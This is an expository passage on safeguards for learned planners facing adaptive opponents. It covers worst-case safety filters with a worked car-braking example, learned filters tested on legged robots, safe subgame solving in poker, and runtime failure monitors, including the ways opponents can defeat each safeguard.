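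When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the immediate failure is in communication, and the operator's perception and plan may both have been correct. Jamming satellite navigation can instead cause an error in the drone's estimate of its own position. If the drone then follows a route that would be sensible from the estimated position, the failure is in perception.

A defender's planner could choose the wrong action even with perfect perception if its simulator left out a rule. Suppose it trained in a simulator where jamming stopped every drone. It might identify a cable-guided drone correctly and still choose to jam it, because jamming had never failed in training. Engineers could add cable-guided drones to the simulator once they knew about them, but the first such drones would arrive before that.

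## Safeguards that do not depend on training coverage

Training will always miss some situations, such as the first use of a cable-guided drone. Engineers can still protect a planner in these situations by overriding dangerous actions, having it work out a new response during play, or detecting that the situation is unfamiliar and handing over control. All these safeguards rely on assumptions about the opponent and can fail if the opponent breaks those assumptions.

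### Worst-case safety filters

A safety filter checks every action the planner proposes and replaces any that could make a failure unavoidable. To build one, engineers define what counts as a failure, such as a collision, and set a limit on what the opponent or the environment can do. The filter then treats everything within the limit as possible, however rare it was in training.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the calculation as

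V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here x is the current state, u is the planner's action, d is the opponent's action (or a disturbance such as wind), and f(x, u, d) is the state that follows. The current safety margin is g(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative once a failure has occurred. V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the planner acts as well as possible and the opponent always replies in the most harmful way. If the planner starts in a state where V(x) is at least zero, it can stay safe.

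Suppose the planner's car follows an opponent's car on a straight road, both at 20 metres per second. The planner's car can brake at 6 m/s², and the engineers assume that the opponent's can brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the opponent brakes fully at once and stops after 25 metres. The planner's car stops after 33.3 metres if it also brakes at once, or after 43.3 metres if it first holds its speed for half a second. With a gap of 15 metres, braking leaves at least 15 + 25 − 33.3 = 6.7 metres between the cars, while holding speed could end in a collision, with a margin of −3.3. Therefore

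V = min{15, max(6.7, −3.3)} = 6.7

The car is safe only if it brakes now, so the filter overrides a policy that would hold speed. If the gap were 20 metres, holding speed would leave at least 1.7 metres, and the filter would allow it.

The filter requires no information about why the opponent might brake or how often other cars did so in training, but its limit on the opponent's braking must be correct. If the opponent's car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops after only 20 metres, and holding speed at a gap of 20 metres can end in a crash. The engineers could instead assume that the car ahead might stop instantly, but the planner would then need a gap of 43.3 metres to hold its speed.

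*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) argues that worst-case filters are not inherently too cautious, because designers can exclude anything they don't care about from what the filters guard against. This works well for wind or rough ground, but an adaptive opponent will look for whatever the designers excluded.

### Filters that have to be learned

Engineers can calculate V exactly only for systems with up to about five or six variables. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) needed a grid of 91 million cells for a simulated race car with five variables, or about 39 values per variable. At the same resolution, a four-legged robot with 36 variables would need about 10^57 cells.

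Hsu and colleagues therefore trained networks to approximate the answer. One network, the safety policy, learned to keep the car safe while a second, the adversary, disturbed its motion within a fixed limit. A third, the critic, learned to estimate V. The problem of coverage returns here, because the networks can be wrong about states that training rarely reached. When they compared the networks with the exact solution, they found that the safety policy could fail from 10.4% of the states that were truly safe.

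The researchers then tested three ways of judging a proposed action, using the exact worst-case disturbance as the attacker:

| How the filter judges an action | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| The critic's estimate of V | 94% |
| One simulated contest against the learned adversary | 99% |
| A check of every disturbance within the limit | 100% |

The last method predicts where the car would go if it took the proposed action and then followed the safety policy. It calculates a region around this path that contains every position the car could reach under any allowed disturbance, and permits the action only if the whole region is clear. A badly trained safety policy makes this filter more cautious but not less safe, because the check doesn't rely on the learned adversary or the critic.

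The guarantee lasts only as long as the program looks ahead, which was five seconds in this test, unless the car can reach a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. The perfect score also applies only to starting states from which the safety policy could keep the car safe under the worst disturbances.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the simulated-contest method to real four-legged robots. About 3.5 times a second, a computer simulates the next three seconds. In the simulation, the robot takes the proposed action and then follows its safety policy while the learned adversary pushes it with up to 50 newtons of force. If the robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the filter allows the real robot to take the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

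The researchers tested one robot by pulling it with a rope and by having it walk over uneven ground, which it had not encountered in training:

| Filter | Pulling: runs without a fall | Pulls withstood | Uneven ground: runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated contest | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic only | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

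With the simulated-contest filter, the robot fell only in runs where the pull exceeded the 50-newton limit. People pulled the rope by hand, so the conditions were not identical for the three versions.

A person with a rope is a weak attacker compared with a trained adversary. In simulation, the filtered robot stayed up in 84% to 89% of games under random pushes, but in only 3% when Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against this particular filter. Some of those falls may have been unavoidable, and nobody can calculate how often a perfect filter would have kept the robot up. Still, the drop resembles what happened when new adversaries attacked the defended Go programs.

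The new adversary could succeed because the filter checks only one predicted attack. A fall in the simulated contest proves that some attack can topple the robot, at least in the simulator, but a robot that survives may still be vulnerable to a better attack. Nguyen and colleagues say that the method should not be relied on alone where a failure would be catastrophic.

Later work has improved these filters without removing this weakness. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a version of the training converges, but only to a local solution, so a very different attack might still work. Oh and colleagues made the filter intervene earlier and more gently. Their filter limits how much of the guaranteed margin an action may use up, whereas the older type waits until the margin is nearly gone, then switches abruptly to the safety policy. In 50 simulated trials with a four-legged robot under attack, the new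 filter prevented every fall. The robot stayed safe in 38% of trials with the switching filter and 16% with no filter. However, the new filter predicted the worst push using the same attacker as the test, so the result does not show how it would perform against an attacker it could not predict.

An exact filter needs a new calculation whenever obstacles move. A single network can learn to handle many layouts, but Jang and Xiao (2026) warn in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that it may silently rate dangerous states as safe in rare layouts. They designed their network so that its remaining errors tend to be cautious, and trained it on counterexamples found by a search. In tests with a simulated drone, the network led to markedly fewer collisions than other methods.

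When a robot works from camera images, engineers may not be able to write down the possible disturbances. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give the example of a robot that slides a fried egg onto a plate without knowing how oily the spatula is. They trained a network on recordings to predict what could plausibly happen next, and their filter guards against the worst of these outcomes. On a real robot arm, this cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. But the filter still depends on training coverage, because the network learned the range of plausible outcomes from the recordings and may leave out the effects of a disturbance that never occurred in them.

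### Filters against an opponent who wants to win

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned filter in a contest between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained the filter first, then trained the playing policy with the filter switched on.

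In simulation, the resulting policy won 76.5% of its games against policies from eight other methods and avoided safety violations in 90% of games. Four of those methods added the same filter to a policy that had trained without it. Adding the filter made these policies safer by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. The policies had not learned to work with the filter, so it often overrode them.

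The researchers also had a person play against the real robot, in a version of the game where one side attacks and the other defends. The robot achieved its aim in seven of ten trials in each role. It avoided safety violations in eight trials as attacker and nine as defender, although it had never trained against a human. These are good results against such an agile opponent, but ten trials per role are too few to show how often a determined person could make the robot fail.

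Wu and colleagues prove that, with perfect filters, no opponent limited to safe moves can exploit an equilibrium strategy for the filtered game. The theorem does not cover opponents willing to crash, and the real filter was imperfect. The tests did include reckless opponents, and the strongest had a win rate against the filtered policy only 11 percentage points above its loss rate. But none had been trained specifically to beat that policy, so its true exploitability could be much higher.

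An opponent can also exploit a filter that works perfectly. A driver who repeatedly cuts in front of the planner's car and slows down can make the filter brake each time, so the car stays safe but may never reach its destination.

### Solving the situation during play

A planner can calculate a new strategy for its current situation instead of relying on what it learned in advance. Go programs do this when they search, although their search still relies on a network that evaluates rings of stones incorrectly. Hidden cards make this harder in poker. A poker program first calculates a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then works out the rest of the hand in more detail during play, which is called subgame solving.

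*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that a program cannot solve a subgame in isolation, because the best strategy there may depend on what the opponent could have done elsewhere. Suppose the opponent gets a high or a low card with equal probability. The opponent can stop, which earns 0.6 points with the high card and loses 0.6 with the low one, or play on and make the planner guess the card. The planner wins one point if it guesses correctly and loses one point if it guesses wrong.

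The planner avoids any loss only by guessing "high" 20% of the time, and it can work this out only if it considers what the opponent would have earned by stopping. If it looks only at the guessing stage and assumes that both cards are equally likely there, every way of guessing seems equally good. But if it guesses "high" half the time, the opponent can stop with every high card and play on with every low one, gaining an average of 0.3 points a game.

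In safe subgame solving, the program lets the opponent choose at the start of the subgame, for each possible hand, between playing on and taking what that hand would have earned against the blueprint. The new strategy therefore must not make any hand more profitable for the opponent than it was against the blueprint. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states the guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. If the blueprint is highly exploitable, the new strategy may be too, but Brown and Sandholm found that solving subgames repeatedly during a hand led to far lower exploitability.

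Brown and Sandholm's method also handles moves that the blueprint does not include. Suppose the blueprint covers bets of 100 and 200 chips and the opponent bets 150. Older programs would treat this bet as either 100 or 200, so an opponent could look for bet sizes where that substitution led to poor responses. Their method instead adds the 150-chip bet to the subgame and then solves the subgame.

Subgame solving during play was a key part of Libratus, which in 2017 became the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Overnight, Libratus also added responses to moves its opponents had used, which made successful tactics harder to repeat. OpenAI Five had no such protection during the weekend it played against the public.

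Several features of poker make this possible, and few physical settings share them. The rules list every legal move, and a player who knows their own two cards has only 1,225 possible pairs to consider for the opponent. A fighter pilot's opponent may be hiding its position, its weapons and a jammer that nobody has seen before. Some newer methods handle larger games by considering only a subset of the possible hidden information, but they still need a model of what the opponent can do. An opponent with an action outside that model can defeat the program, however well it solves the modeled game.

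A planner driving on the road may also have only a fraction of a second to choose each action. The guarantee against exploitation does not apply to traffic, because traffic is not a two-player zero-sum game.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A runtime monitor watches the planner and raises an alarm when something seems wrong, so that a cautious fallback policy or a person can take over. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that looks for erratic behaviour, where a robot's plans conflict from moment to moment, and for a lack of progress, where the plans are consistent but the robot stalls or drifts away from its task.

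Robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes, so unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to raise an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore combines two scores. One measures how unusual the robot's observations are, and the other measures how widely its possible next actions vary. The monitor predicts a failure only when both scores are high. It predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one high score. That version reacts sooner and misses fewer failures, so the paper suggests it for robots that could injure people.

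Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of 10,000 runs, and its monitor catches 91% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of successful runs. The monitor would raise 91 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about one alarm in six would be real, so operators might start to ignore them.

Published scores can also make monitors look better than they are. Researchers often report the probability that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But a successful run usually ends when the task is done, while a failed one continues until time runs out. According to *EgoOddball* (2026), an earlier study found that a counter tracking only how long a run had lasted scored a perfect 1.0. When that study controlled for run length by looking at the early part of each run, one monitor's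 score fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

The average time to detection can mislead too. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines it over only the failures that the monitor detects, so a monitor that catches one failure in ten gets an excellent result if it catches that one quickly.

An opponent can evade a monitor by creating a situation that looks familiar but the planner misjudges. KataGo had trained on many ring positions by the time new adversaries beat it, so a novelty detector might not have flagged their attacks. A monitor based on KataGo's confidence would have done little better against the original attack, because that confidence usually stayed high until it was too late to avoid losing.

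Novelty is sometimes a warning sign. A monitor could have detected the unusual activity that the adversarial blocker caused in the runner's network, but it would also have flagged the nearly harmless opponent that moved at random.

An opponent can also trigger the fallback on purpose. If a driverless car stops whenever it sees something unfamiliar, anyone can stop it by putting an unfamiliar object in front of it. Engineers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will miss more real failures. The monitors described here were not tested against people trying to set them off, so it is hard to know how easy this is.

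The fallback also has to be safe in the situation that triggered it. Stopping may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. If the fallback is to hand control to a person, they may need several seconds to understand what is happening, and they cannot take over a drone if the enemy has jammed its radio link.

### What engineers must know about the opponent

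| Safeguard | What engineers must know in advance | How an opponent can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | The limits of what the opponent can physically do | Exceed the limits, exploit errors in a learned filter, or provoke constant overrides |
| Solving during play | The opponent's possible moves, aims and hidden information | Use a move that the model lacks |
| Detection and handover | Which fallback will be safe against the opponent | Make a dangerous situation look familiar, or trigger the fallback on purpose |

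A safety filter is the best choice when the opponent's aims are unknown but physics limits what it can do, as with another car on the road. Subgame solving requires much more knowledge of the opponent, but it can help the planner win as well as avoid disaster. A monitor can learn what is normal without any model of the opponent, so detection seems to require the least knowledge, though engineers still need to know something about the opponent to choose a fallback. For example, slowing down protects a car from most careless drivers but may help someone who is trying to trap it.

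One safeguard can also make up for the weaknesses of another. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that future systems could detect a change in conditions and adjust the filter's limits while the robot is running. A car that measured the vehicle ahead braking at 10 m/s² could assume from then on that other vehicles might brake as hard. The adjustment would help in later encounters, but it might come too late in the first. In the earlier example with a gap of 20 metres, a car that held its speed for half a second before noticing the harder braking would still crash.
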